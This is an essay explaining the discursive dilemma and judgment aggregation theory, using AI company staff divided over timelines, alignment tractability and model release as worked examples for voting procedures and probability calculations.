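# The discursive dilemma in AI companies' judgments about timelines, alignment difficulty and deployment

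## How consistent staff can produce an inconsistent official position

The discursive dilemma occurs when every member of a group reasons consistently, yet a majority accepts each reason for a decision and a majority rejects the decision itself. Legal scholars found the problem in courts, and philosophers and economists later built it into the general theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a group can combine its members' views on several connected questions. The dilemma can arise wherever a group has to defend its reasons as well as its decisions, as companies that develop advanced AI often do. Their staff may disagree about when very capable systems will arrive, how hard it will be to make them safe, and whether the company should be building them at all.

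Three colleagues at such a company, Ann, Ben and Cara, have to judge two claims. S is "powerful AI will arrive within five years whatever we do", and T is "alignment is tractable enough for our safety work to succeed". S concerns timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will match or outdo people at most intellectual work. T concerns alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to get such a system to reliably pursue what its developers intend. Both are matters of degree, but S and T turn them into yes-or-no questions.

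The three agree that the company should build if and only if S and T are both true. The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, staying out prevents nothing, and a developer whose safety work succeeds does some good by taking part. If S is false, building may speed up the arrival of powerful AI that could have waited, and if T is false, the company adds another dangerous system to the world.

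| | S: within five years whatever we do | T: alignment is tractable enough | We should build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each person in the table holds consistent views. Ann accepts both claims and wants to build. Ben thinks powerful AI is close but doubts that the safety work will succeed, so he opposes building. Cara trusts the safety work but thinks there is more time, so she opposes it too. But if the company adopts the majority view on each of the three questions, its official position is that both conditions of its own rule are met and that it should not build, even though the rule then requires it to.

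A different pair of people forms the majority in each column. Ann and Ben accept S, Ann and Cara accept T, and only Ann accepts both. The same can happen in a large group. Suppose that of 100 staff, 35 accept both claims, 30 accept only S, 30 accept only T and 5 accept neither. Then 65 accept S and 65 accept T, but 65 oppose building.

### The terms

The *agenda* is the set of connected propositions on which a group must take a view. Here it contains S, T, "we should build", the rule, and the denial of each. S and T are the *premises*, "we should build" is the *conclusion*, and "build if and only if both hold" is the *connecting rule*. A person's *judgment set* contains all the propositions on the agenda that they accept. Ben's contains S, the denial of T, the denial of "we should build", and the rule. The *profile* is the collection of everyone's judgment sets, shown in the table as the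 rows for Ann, Ben and Cara.

*Proposition-wise majority* produces the bottom row by taking each proposition separately and giving the group whatever judgment most members hold. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, sets the threshold for a group of *n* members at (*n* + 1)/2 supporters if *n* is odd and *n*/2 + 1 if *n* is even. An even-sized group can therefore tie and have no view on some question. The discursive dilemma occurs when this method gives the group an inconsistent set of judgments even though each member's own set is consistent.

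"Accept" has a narrow meaning here. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) model a judgment as an act of assent, which a person either performs or does not, and not as a credence, a degree of belief such as "70 per cent likely". They also distinguish not affirming a proposition from affirming its denial, so an engineer who will not say whether alignment is tractable has not judged it intractable. Their formal model, however, assumes that everyone takes a side on every proposition. Mongin doubts that assumption, since it rules out abstention. It probably fits AI staff badly, because plenty of sensible people have no settled view on T.

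A company's *official position* is what it states or acts on as its own view, regardless of who personally holds that view. Philosophers have argued over whether the dilemma proves that groups have minds of their own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of that claim and concludes that the theory bears on the design of institutions but not on whether group minds exist. An official position requires only a document or decision that outsiders can attribute to the company, so a company can have one without having a group mind.

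### From courts to any group that gives reasons

The problem came out of American legal scholarship. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), law professors at New York University, complained that theories of adjudication focused on appellate courts but ignored the fact that these courts are groups. According to Mongin, the paradox first appears in an article Kornhauser published alone in 1992. It became central a year later in Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), which also suggested that judges who face it should first vote on which voting procedure to use.

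Kornhauser and Sager's standard example is a breach of contract case. Three judges must find the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge finds both. Another finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds conduct that would have been a breach but no valid contract. Their findings follow the same pattern as the rows for Ann, Ben and Cara. If the judges vote on the case as a whole, the defendant wins two to one. If they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, the plaintiff wins. Kornhauser and Sager called this the *doctrinal paradox* because legal doctrine determines which issues matter and how they combine. Mongin adds that they invented the case because the real ones they examined were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical.

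Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem does not depend on doctrine and can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons. He called it "discursive" because of this reliance on reasons, and a "dilemma" because the group must choose between two unattractive options, which is not strictly a paradox. In his example, the workers who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the measure would be effective. One worker thinks the danger is serious but the measure useless, another thinks the measure is effective but the danger slight, and only the third accepts both points. A majority therefore accepts each reason for buying the protection, but a majority also favours keeping the pay rise.

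Pettit also describes the reverse case, where any one reason is enough. The workers will introduce a clocking-in system if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everybody that their colleagues are doing their share. One worker accepts only the productivity argument, one accepts only the reassurance argument, and one accepts neither. The workers therefore reject each argument by two to one but support the system by two to one. The same thing can happen at an AI company that withholds any model that fails either of two safety tests. Three reviewers could split so that a majority passes the model on each test but a majority also wants to withhold it.

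One objection is that groups rarely agree on which reasons should settle a question. Pettit accepts this for large groups such as electorates. He rejects it for groups that want a common justification for what they do and for bodies that must decide on stated grounds, such as corporations bound by policies their shareholders have endorsed. Even an easygoing group that never discusses its reasons builds up a record of past judgments that limits what it can consistently say next. This reply seems strong for an AI company that has published its conditions for releasing a model, but it has much less force for one that announces decisions without explaining them.

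The theory applies even though companies seldom put such questions to a staff vote. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) defines an aggregation rule as any function from individual views to a collective one, including informal and implicit mechanisms. A manager who drafts a strategy paper by asking what most staff think about each topic in turn is therefore applying proposition-wise majority.

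The nearest published parallel to Ann's company comes from climate policy. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) imagine three expert policymakers deciding whether to cut car emissions radically. All agree that the cut is justified if and only if severe warming is coming and no new technology will avert it. The first expects severe warming and no such technology, and so favours the cut. The second expects both and the third expects neither, so they oppose it. Majorities therefore hold that severe warming is coming, that no new technology will avert it, and that the cut is unjustified. As in the AI case, the experts forecast a danger and whether a technical remedy will succeed, and an expensive decision depends on both forecasts.

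Theorists worked this out for courts and committees. Dietrich and List mention AI, but only in connection with merging databases or combining the inputs of several AI agents. This report's application of the theory to the beliefs of AI company staff is mostly new, and it is sound only to the extent that AI companies resemble courts and committees.

### Two problems under neighbouring names

Mongin distinguishes the doctrinal paradox from the discursive dilemma, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. The doctrinal paradox occurs when voting on the case gives one answer and voting on the issues gives another. It requires someone to have labelled certain propositions as issues and one as the outcome. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of collective judgments, and it requires no such labels. List and Pettit reach it by treating the legal doctrine as one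 more proposition on which the judges vote. The court then accepts, by majority, that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, that the defendant is not liable, and (unanimously) that a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach. Those four statements cannot all be true. This formulation allowed List and Pettit to prove that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions can always avoid such contradictions.

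If a company's management polls staff only on whether to build, it gets a clear answer but doesn't learn that a poll on S and T would have supported the opposite one. This is the doctrinal paradox, and it can go unnoticed for years. The discursive dilemma appears once the company records all the majority views in a strategy document or on a website, where any reader can compare them.

Mongin also thinks that the move from one to the other lost something. A legal doctrine may be closer to a command than to a belief, and judges do not ordinarily vote on commands. The same is true of some connecting rules in companies. If a board has ruled that the company builds only when S and T both hold, staff may apply the rule without believing it, and a survey of their opinions about it would be irrelevant.

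### What the dilemma is not

The inconsistency requires several connected propositions, and it requires judgments rather than tastes. If Ann, Ben and Cara had only S to settle, they would split two to one and the company would have a coherent view with one dissenter. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing a restaurant, two of whom prefer the bistro, one for its food and one because it is nearby. A vote on their reasons would select the other restaurant, but this should not concern anyone. S and T, by contrast, are true or false regardless of what Ann and her colleagues would like. Whether to build is probably a mixture of judgment and taste. To the extent that staff simply want to build, or want not to, a mismatch with the majority view of the reasons is no more troubling than it is among the three friends.

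The dilemma also differs from one person's inconsistency. If Ben accepted S, T and the rule and still opposed building, a colleague could point out the error and he could correct it. Nobody in the table has made such an error, so teaching the whole staff logic would not help. Pettit imagines a car buyer composed of an economic self, an ecological self and a social self, who between them hold that a car is desirable, that a Volvo is the right car, and that they should not buy a Volvo. We would hardly credit such a person with a mind, but a group can show the same pattern even when all its members are sane.

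Outsiders cannot easily tell a discursive dilemma from insincerity. A company that says alignment is tractable and powerful AI is near, and then declines to build it, may be saying things its leaders do not believe. But an honest spokesman who reported the majority view on each question would give the same impression. A contradiction between stated reasons and conduct is therefore weak evidence of bad faith on its own, and the mere possibility of a discursive dilemma is an equally weak defence. Distinguishing the two requires the profile of individual judgments, which companies do not usually publish.

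The closest relative is the voting cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three managers rank three options for a finished model:

- launch, then delay, then cancel;
- cancel, then launch, then delay;
- delay, then cancel, then launch.

Majorities prefer launching to delaying, delaying to cancelling, and cancelling to launching, so the group's preferences form a cycle. In a cycle, people rank alternatives and don't have to give reasons, whereas Ann, Ben and Cara face a single yes-or-no decision and disagree about the grounds for it. The two problems still have the same form. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, rewrites each ranking as a row of yes-or-no answers to questions such as "is launching better than delaying?", and treats the requirement that rankings not be cyclic as the connecting rule. The resulting rows are the same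 as those of Ann, Ben and Cara. Mongin notes that Condorcet had already seen the problem somewhat in this way, since he called the propositions chosen by the majority an "inconsistent system".

### When staff dispute the connecting rule

The example assumes that Ann, Ben and Cara agree on how S and T bear on building, but people in the field disagree about this. Some take short timelines as a reason not to build, because if powerful AI is five years off, safety research has little time left, and another well-funded developer may shorten that time further. Others would consider T alone a sufficient reason to build.

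Dietrich and List show that the dilemma can arise even when members dispute the rule linking the premises to the conclusion, because the group can also take a view on the rule itself. Their example about greenhouse gases and Arctic ice can be adapted to AI companies. Suppose three colleagues consider the propositions "powerful AI will arrive within five years", "if it will, we should build", and "we should build". The first accepts all three. The second accepts the short timeline, rejects the rule because short timelines call for restraint, and opposes building. The third accepts the rule but thinks powerful AI is decades away, and also opposes building. Each of them is consistent, yet two of the three accept the timeline, two accept the rule, and two reject the conclusion that follows from them.

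## Why no simple voting rule removes the problem, and how often it arises

For a single question such as S, a group has little reason to use anything but a majority vote. May's theorem of 1952 shows that majority voting is the only way of choosing between two options that works for every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, treats the options alike and responds when a voter changes sides. The problem arises when the group must also judge T and decide whether to build. A company might then try another rule, such as requiring two-thirds support or unanimity. But in 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule that keeps three features of majority voting can produce consistent judgments for every possible division of opinion.

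### The theorem

The theorem covers any group of two or more people and any agenda that contains two separate propositions P and Q, the compound "P and Q", and the denials of all three. In these cases, no rule for turning individual judgment sets into a collective one can satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and also always produce a collective set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed. At Ann's company, P is S and Q is T, and "P and Q" amounts to "we should build" as long as everyone treats the connecting rule as fixed.

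*Universal domain* requires the rule to give a result for every profile in which each person's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A company cannot choose how its staff will split on timelines after the next model comes out, so it cannot rely on a rule that works only for some splits. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same if employees exchange judgment sets, so the chief executive's opinion counts as much as a new engineer's.

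*Systematicity* requires that the company's view on a proposition depend only on who accepts that proposition, and that the same standard apply to every proposition. If a bare majority is enough for the company to hold that alignment is tractable, a bare majority must also be enough for it to hold that alignment is not tractable, or that the company should build.

The remaining requirements concern the company's own judgment set. The set is *complete* if it contains each proposition on the agenda or its denial, and *consistent*, in List and Pettit's narrow sense, if it never contains both. It is *deductively closed* if it contains everything on the agenda that follows from its other contents. If a company accepted S, accepted T and denied "S and T", its judgments would be consistent in this narrow sense but not deductively closed. Adding "S and T" to satisfy closure would make them inconsistent.

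The proof takes a rule that supposedly meets all these requirements and finds a profile that defeats it.

1. By systematicity, the company's verdict on a proposition depends only on which employees accept it. By anonymity, only their number can matter. Two propositions with equally many supporters must therefore get the same verdict.
2. By universal domain, the rule has to produce a result for Ann, Ben and Cara. S has two supporters among them, T has two, and "not both S and T" has two. The company must accept all three of these propositions or none of them.
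3. If it accepts all three, closure makes it accept "S and T" too, and it contradicts itself.
4. If it accepts none, completeness makes it accept "S and T", because it has not accepted the denial. Closure then makes it accept S, which it has just failed to accept.

The argument extends to any larger odd number of staff if people are added in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to S, to T and to "not both", so the three counts stay equal. With an even number of staff, exactly half may accept "S and T". The voting rule must then give that proposition and its denial the same verdict, so the company either contradicts itself or has no view.

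The proof does not assume majority voting, so the theorem also applies to a two-thirds rule, to unanimity, and even to a rule under which the company adopts the minority's view. List and Pettit compare it with Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options meets a similar list of conditions. Neither theorem follows straightforwardly from the other.

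Later theorems ruled out many similar rules, as List (2012) explains in *Judgment aggregation*. Pauly and van Hees dropped anonymity and found that only dictatorships remain, where the group always adopts the judgments of one fixed person. They and Dietrich then kept only the first part of systematicity, and on somewhat richer agendas this added only rules that give the same answer whatever anyone thinks. Nehring and Puppe identified exactly which agendas cause the problem. A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if they cannot all be true but removing any one makes the rest consistent, as with S, T and "we should not build". If an agenda contains such a set with three or more members, dictatorships are the only systematic rules that meet the other requirements and never let extra support harm a proposition. On simpler agendas, majority voting works. Dokow and Holzman also derived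 dictatorship, using only the first part of systematicity and no assumption about extra support. They instead assumed that the group adopts any proposition everyone accepts and that the propositions on the agenda are tightly interlinked.

### What each escape costs

A company can give up anonymity by letting executives decide, or give up the equal treatment of propositions by voting only on the premises. The other ways to avoid the dilemma give up other requirements, and most are less familiar.

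One escape is to give up universal domain, since majority voting works if staff disagreements follow a certain pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls a profile *unidimensionally aligned* if people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. The line might run from the most to the least worried about AI, and the dividing point can differ between propositions. With an odd number of people, the side that includes the middle person is always a majority. The majority therefore agrees with the middle person on every proposition, and the company adopts that person's consistent judgment set. With an even number, the company adopts whatever the middle two agree on and is left without a view only where the vote is tied.

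Ann, Ben and Cara cannot form such a line. In a line of three, anyone who disagrees with both of the others about some proposition has to stand at an end. Cara alone rejects S, Ben alone rejects T, and Ann alone wants to build, so all three would have to stand at an end, but a line has only two.

The same obstacle arises in a company of any size. With two premises that are both needed for the conclusion, staff can line up only if nobody shares Ann's views, or nobody shares Ben's, or nobody shares Cara's. One employee of each kind is enough to prevent this, and an AI company with hundreds of staff very probably has all three. Alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. A company with 900 Anns, one Ben and one Cara cannot be aligned, yet it has no dilemma, because most of its staff accept both premises. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group to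 that point, though they note that others doubt this. Management could also hire people who think alike, but it would then lose disagreement from which it might have learned something about S and T.

Giving up completeness lets the company have no view on some questions. It adopts a proposition only if a large enough share of staff accept it. If more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the staff accept each proposition in a minimally inconsistent set of *k* propositions, then fewer than 1/*k* reject any given one. The staff who reject at least one therefore make up less than *k* × 1/*k* of the total, which is less than everyone. At least one person must then accept all *k* propositions, which no consistent person can do. So the company can never adopt the whole set. If *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* keeps the company consistent.

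For S, T and "we should not build", *k* is 3 and the threshold is two thirds. Support must exceed two thirds, because each of these propositions has exactly two supporters among Ann, Ben and Cara. If staff also vote on the connecting rule, *k* is 4 and the threshold rises to three quarters. Exactly three quarters is not enough, because a fourth colleague who accepted S and T, opposed building and rejected the rule would give each of the four conflicting propositions three supporters out of four.

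List and Pettit originally took *k* to be the number of propositions on which the group votes, but List reports a later result with Dietrich that instead uses the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. Suppose a company votes on twenty propositions and it never takes more than three of them to produce a contradiction. The later result then lowers the threshold from 95 per cent to two thirds.

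A supermajority rule can produce a stalemate. In the company of 100 where 65 people accept S, 65 accept T and 65 oppose building, no view reaches the required 67, so the company has no position on timelines, alignment or building. It will still either build or not build, but it will have no official reason for its choice. List thinks that bodies with a strongly consensual culture, such as the UN Security Council, may accept this risk of stalemate. The rule seems less suited to a company that has to decide by a launch date.

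Even when some views reach the threshold, the company may have no position on a question that those views settle. Suppose 70 of the 100 accept S, 70 accept T, 40 accept both, and everyone accepts the rule. The company adopts S, T and the rule. But 40 people favour building and 60 oppose it, so neither view reaches the threshold and the company has no position on whether to build. If it draws the conclusion anyway, it builds against the wishes of 60 per cent of its staff and no longer applies one standard to every proposition. List also reports that on sufficiently interlinked agendas, requiring the company to accept whatever follows from its views leaves only *oligarchies*, in which the company accepts exactly what every member of some fixed group accepts. If all staff are to count equally, that group has to be the whole staff, and any one person can block anything.

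A company can give all staff equal weight and still hold a view on every question if it applies different standards to claims and their denials. Suppose it adopts each of S, T and "we should build" only if everyone accepts it, and otherwise adopts its denial. The company cannot contradict itself, because if everyone accepts S and everyone accepts T, everyone wants to build. But this rule makes denials far too easy to adopt, even if it might appeal as a safety measure because a single objector can stop the project. If 99 of 100 staff think alignment is tractable, the company officially holds that it is not. One sceptic about timelines would also commit the company to the view that powerful AI will not arrive within five years, which is not a cautious assumption.

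*Distance-based* rules, which List credits to Pigozzi (2006), treat reasons and decisions alike. The company adopts the consistent judgment set with the fewest disagreements, added up over all staff and all propositions. When the dilemma arises over S, T and building, the company overturns the narrowest of the three majorities. With Ann, Ben and Cara, all three majorities are two to one, so the result is a three-way tie. In a bigger company the rule usually gives an answer, but the answer to one question depends on votes about another. If a few people change their minds about timelines, the company's official view on alignment may change.

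Of the last two escapes, one lets the company contradict itself and the other lets it refuse to accept what follows from its own views. List and Pettit reject both because such judgments could hardly guide action.

### How often to expect it

A company could reasonably refuse to accept any of these drawbacks if the dilemma hardly ever arose. List calculated how likely it is in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), later published as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). In his model, everyone accepts the connecting rule, and each person independently accepts both premises, only S, only T, or neither, with fixed probabilities that are the same for everyone. The dilemma occurs when more than half the group accept S, more than half accept T, and fewer than half accept both.

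Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. Three people can then hold 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely profiles. The dilemma requires one person with Ann's views, one with Ben's and one with Cara's, which can happen in 6 ways, so its probability is 6/64, or about 9 per cent. In a very large group, majorities for and against S are equally likely, and so are majorities for and against T. Both premises therefore win a majority about a quarter of the time. The share of people who accept both premises stays close to a quarter and almost never reaches half, so the probability of the dilemma tends to 25 per cent as the group grows. It is already 22 per cent for 11 people and almost 25 per cent for 31.

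The published article also considers a different assumption, that every division of the group among the four combinations is equally likely, so a unanimous company is as likely as any particular mixture. The dilemma is then rarer. It arises in only one of the 20 possible divisions of three people, and its probability tends to one in eight as the group grows.

Neither assumption is a good description of a real staff, and small departures from equal chances matter a great deal in large groups. List gives these probabilities, here rounded:

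| Both / only S / only T / neither (%) | 3 people | 31 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 29% | 34% | 61% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12% | 44% | 42% | 22% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 91% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

In a committee of three, whether the dilemma arises is mostly luck. As the group grows, the actual share of people with each combination of views gets close to its probability. The dilemma then becomes practically certain if those probabilities put S above half, T above half and "both" below half, and it practically disappears if any of the three is clearly on the other side of half. The table also shows that this can take a very large staff when one of the three is close to half.

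A more natural guess for an AI company is that most staff accept each premise. If 60 per cent accept S, 60 per cent accept T and the two views are unrelated, only 36 per cent accept both. The probability of the dilemma is then about 12 per cent among three people and about 96 per cent among 101. If the views are unrelated and the same share of a large staff accepts each premise, the dilemma is almost certain when that share is between 50 and about 71 per cent (the square root of one half). Above 71 per cent, more than half accept both premises.

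More premises widen the range. Its upper end is 79 per cent for three premises, 87 per cent for five and 93 per cent for ten. Suppose a company will release a model only if it meets five conditions, and for each condition, 80 per cent of staff think the model meets it. If their views on the conditions are unrelated, only about a third of staff think the model meets all five, so about two-thirds are against release despite a large majority on every condition.

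List reaches the same boundary by asking how reliable people are. If both premises are true and each person has a chance of between 50 and 71 per cent of judging each one correctly, the probability of the dilemma approaches 1 as the group grows. If either premise is false, the probability approaches 0 as long as each person's chance is above 50 per cent, because the majority correctly rejects the false premise. On these assumptions, a large company with moderately reliable staff meets the dilemma only when both premises are true and its rule therefore requires it to build. If either of two reasons is enough for a decision, such as withholding a model that fails either of two safety tests, the dilemma appears only when neither reason holds. It is hard to know whether these results apply to AI companies, because nobody can yet check whether their staff judge T correctly more than half the time.

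List thinks the dilemma is a more serious practical threat than Condorcet's voting cycles. Under similarly modest assumptions about reliability, cycles become vanishingly rare in large groups, while the dilemma can become certain. His field evidence is anecdotal. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied a 1990 California referendum in which voters accepted two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third. Fewer than 6 per cent of the voters in their sample had endorsed that combination. This was not a discursive dilemma, because no further decision depended on the three results, but it would presumably have become one if the state had also held a vote on the winning package as a whole.

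### When views on the premises go together

The 60 per cent calculation assumed that people's views on timelines are independent of their views on alignment. List warns that his results on reliability depend heavily on the same kind of assumption. If everyone is either right about both S and T or wrong about both, the dilemma cannot occur.

Short of that extreme, the link must still be strong to prevent the dilemma. When 60 per cent accept each premise, the share who accept both can be anything from 20 to 60 per cent, and a majority for building requires more than 50. More than 83 per cent of the people who accept S must therefore also accept T, compared with 60 per cent when the views are unrelated. A link in the other direction can create the dilemma. If 72 per cent accept each premise and the views are unrelated, about 52 per cent accept both, and a large company narrowly avoids the dilemma.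 If people who accept S tend to reject T, the share who accept both can fall to 44 per cent, which is short of a majority. But once the shares accepting each premise add up to more than 150 per cent, more than half the staff must accept both, and no pattern of views can produce the dilemma.

At an AI company, people who accept S could be either more or less likely to accept T. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to doubt that safety research will be ready in time, which makes accepting both less common. But people who accept both have the best reason to take a job at a company that builds such systems, so hiring may favour them. To work out which effect is stronger, a company needs to know who accepts both, because separate totals for S and T don't show this.

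Colleagues also influence one another. If 1,000 employees copy their opinions from ten respected researchers, the result is about as unpredictable as a vote among ten people, and the near-certainties for large groups no longer apply. List expects his results for large groups to hold, with modifications, under some kinds of dependence between people. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) points out that theorists knew little about the paradox's likelihood beyond a few simple distributions, and uses smoothed analysis to study a model in which people's underlying judgments may be correlated in any way.

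### Longer agendas and divided groups

A real company has to take a view on far more than three connected propositions. *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups* (Kopecky and Betz, 2024) simulated groups of 51 people voting on 20 propositions. Each run generated arguments connecting the propositions and gave every simulated person a view on all 20 that was consistent with those arguments. It then took a majority vote on each proposition and checked whether the results were consistent. The paper also varied how tightly the arguments constrained people, from a loosest setting that allowed 4,096 consistent judgment sets to a tightest that allowed 16.

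One series of about 10,800 runs varied the *diversity* of opinion. The program sorted people into clusters with similar views, and the diversity score was the chance that two people picked at random belonged to different clusters. Another series of about 10,700 runs varied *polarization*, which measured how unevenly people's views were spaced from one another. Polarization is lowest when everybody agrees and highest when the group splits into two united camps that disagree about everything.

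| Score | Consistent results, by diversity | Consistent results, by polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Inconsistency became steadily more common as diversity increased, but highly polarized groups did fairly well at avoiding it. Kopecky and Betz explain this by the number of clusters. When a large cluster agrees on many propositions, it can determine the majority view on all of them, and those views are consistent because each member's views are. A group with scattered opinions has no such cluster, so different people make up the majority on each proposition, as with Ann, Ben and Cara. More than half the group held identical views in only 2 per cent of the diversity runs and 15 per cent of the polarization runs, too few for that simpler explanation to account for the pattern.

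If an AI company's staff split into two hostile camps, one eager to build and one opposed, the company could therefore have a coherent official position even though nearly half the staff rejected all of it. Staff who formed their views on timelines, alignment, competitors and regulation more independently might get on better, but the company's official position could still be inconsistent.

Adding arguments did not solve the problem in diverse groups, and in the most diverse ones it made inconsistent results more common. More arguments rule out more combinations of views, so a majority result that no single cluster has shaped is less likely to match one of the combinations that remain. A longer list of agreed arguments is therefore unlikely to solve the problem for an AI company while the evidence still allows reasonable people to disagree.

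The percentages don't estimate how often real expert groups contradict themselves, because the program built its groups to cover the whole range of diversity and polarization, and nobody could abstain or change their mind. Kopecky and Betz treat the results as a sign of where majority voting is risky. They name one case that applies directly to AI companies, in which an outsider polls experts separately and reports the majority answer to each question. The experts never see the combined result, so a contradiction can easily go unnoticed. Kopecky and Betz advise against using this method on diverse opinions without checking that the answers are consistent.

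## Voting on the reasons or voting on the decision

A company can avoid an inconsistent official position by voting on fewer questions. Under the *premise-based procedure*, staff vote by majority on each premise, and the company derives its decision by applying the connecting rule to the results. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, staff each work out privately what the company should do and vote by majority only on that, so the company adopts no view on the premises. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List (2006) associates voting on premises with groups that want to justify their decisions publicly, and voting on conclusions with groups that only need to agree on what to do.

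Ann, Ben and Cara reach opposite decisions under the two procedures. S and T each pass by two to one, so the company builds if they vote on the premises, but a direct vote on the decision goes two to one against building.

Premise-based voting avoids List and Pettit's impossibility theorem by giving up systematicity, and conclusion-based voting avoids it by limiting the agenda to a single question. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) leaves out conclusion-based voting because it never produces a complete set of judgments.

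### Why the two can differ in only one direction

Premise-based voting can lead the company to build when a direct vote would not, but the reverse cannot happen. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) show this with vote shares in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*. Let *x* be the share of staff who accept both S and T, *y* the share who accept only S, and *z* the share who accept only T.

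- Under the conclusion-based procedure, the company builds if and only if *x* > ½.
- Under the premise-based procedure, it builds if and only if *x* + *y* > ½ and *x* + *z* > ½.

Since *y* and *z* cannot be negative, *x* > ½ guarantees both other inequalities. The converse fails for Ann, Ben and Cara because all three shares are one third, so each premise gets two thirds of the vote but building gets only one third.

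The same argument holds for any number of premises, as long as building requires all of them. Everyone who accepts the whole list accepts each premise on it, so a majority for the list is also a majority for each premise.

Rewording the rule doesn't change the outcome. "Build if and only if S and T are both true" is equivalent to "hold back if and only if S is false or T is false". If staff vote on whether S and T are false, those who accepted S now vote that it isn't false, and the company still builds.

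A different rule can reverse the result. Suppose a company releases its models by default and withholds one only if the model has dangerous capabilities and the safeguards cannot contain them. One reviewer thinks both conditions are met, another thinks the capabilities are dangerous but the safeguards are good, and a third thinks the safeguards are poor but the capabilities are harmless. A vote on each condition leads the company to withhold the model, while a direct vote on the decision leads to release. Premise-based voting therefore favours whichever action requires several things to be true at once, whether that action is bold or cautious. The company determines which action that is when it decides where the burden of proof lies.

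With three premises, the premise-based procedure can even produce a decision that everybody opposes. Suppose a model must pass tests for cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control, and each of three reviewers thinks it fails a different one. The reviewers vote two to one that the model passes each test, so the company releases a model that all three want to withhold. This can't happen with only two premises, because if nobody accepted both, the supporters of S and the supporters of T would be different people, and the two groups could not both be majorities.

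### Which procedure is right more often

S and T are claims of fact, so one procedure may lead to the correct decision more often than the other. Suppose that three members each have a 0.7 chance of judging each premise correctly, whether it is true or false, and that all their judgments are independent.

Under the premise-based procedure, the majority is right about a premise if all three members are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. These add up to 0.784, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.216. To build, the company must accept both premises:

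- if both are true, the probability is 0.784 × 0.784 = 0.615;
- if exactly one is true, it is 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169;
- if neither is true, it is 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.047.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, what matters is the probability *q* that a single member accepts both premises. At least two of the three do so with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*):

- if both premises are true, *q* = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability of building is 0.118 + 0.367 = 0.485;
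- if exactly one is true, *q* = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it is 0.009 + 0.105 = 0.114;
- if neither is true, *q* = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and it is 0.001 + 0.022 = 0.023.

| What is true | Right decision | Builds, premise-based | Builds, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | Build | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Only one of them | Do not build | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| Neither | Do not build | 0.047 | 0.023 |

In every row, premise-based voting makes the company more likely to build, as the one-direction result implies. The company therefore misses fewer chances to build when building is right, but also builds more often when building is wrong.

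With three members, the procedures differ only when one member has Ann's views, one has Ben's and one has Cara's. The probability of that is 0.130 if both premises are true and 0.056 if exactly one is, a ratio of 7 to 3. Each member is right 70 per cent of the time, and two accept T while one rejects it, so the votes are 7/3 times as likely if T is true as if it is false. A direct vote ignores this evidence, because it counts Cara's opposition to building but not her opinion that alignment is tractable.

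Throwing evidence away can still be sensible if one error is much worse than the other. If the company thinks it equally likely that both premises are true and that exactly one is, premise-based voting is better unless building wrongly is more than 7/3 times as bad as wrongly holding back. Many people who worry about advanced AI would put that ratio far higher. But they should not be satisfied with a direct majority vote either, since the company would still build wrongly 11 per cent of the time when one premise is false. If it built only when all three members were in favour, that figure would fall to 0.21³, or about 1 per cent, but the probability of building when both premises are true would also fall, from 0.485 to 0.118. List likewise recommends supermajorities for groups that mainly want to avoid accepting something false.

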